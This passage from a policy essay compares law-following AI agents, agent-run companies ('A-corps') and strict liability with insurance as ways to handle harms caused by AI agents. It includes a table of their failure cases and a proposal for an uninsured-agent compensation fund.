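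The proposals fail in different places:

| Problem | Law-following agents | A-corps | Strict liability with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal act that nobody is watching | Prevented, if the agent recognises it and obeys | Deterred, if the agent expects the company to pay | Compensated, if someone traces it |
| Harm that breaks no law | Not covered | Covered only if the law makes the company pay | Covered, if it harms others |
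| Operator with few assets | Doesn't matter, if the agent obeys | Worse, unless the company must hold enough capital | Covered up to the policy's limit |
| Operator nobody can find | Helps, if the operator hasn't retrained the model | Helps only where businesses refuse unregistered agents | Needs a separate fund |
| Operator who wants the harm | Agent refuses, unless retrained | A registered owner is liable | Many policies exclude it |

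The separate fund has a precedent in Britain, where motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar levy on agents' insurance could compensate the valve maker if nobody found out who rented the warehouse, but it would not hold that person accountable.

Insurance could also serve some of the registry's functions. If suppliers accepted automated orders only with a valid policy number, they would know that an identified company backed each order and that there was money to pay for a mistake. The bathroom firm could get such a policy without giving its agent a company to run. Insurance wouldn't give the agent its own reason to behave, as A-corps are meant to. But there is still little evidence that agents would respond as the paper's proposal requires, and a government could add A-corps later if the evidence improved. Abolishing them would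 be much harder once they held property and owed money to thousands of people.
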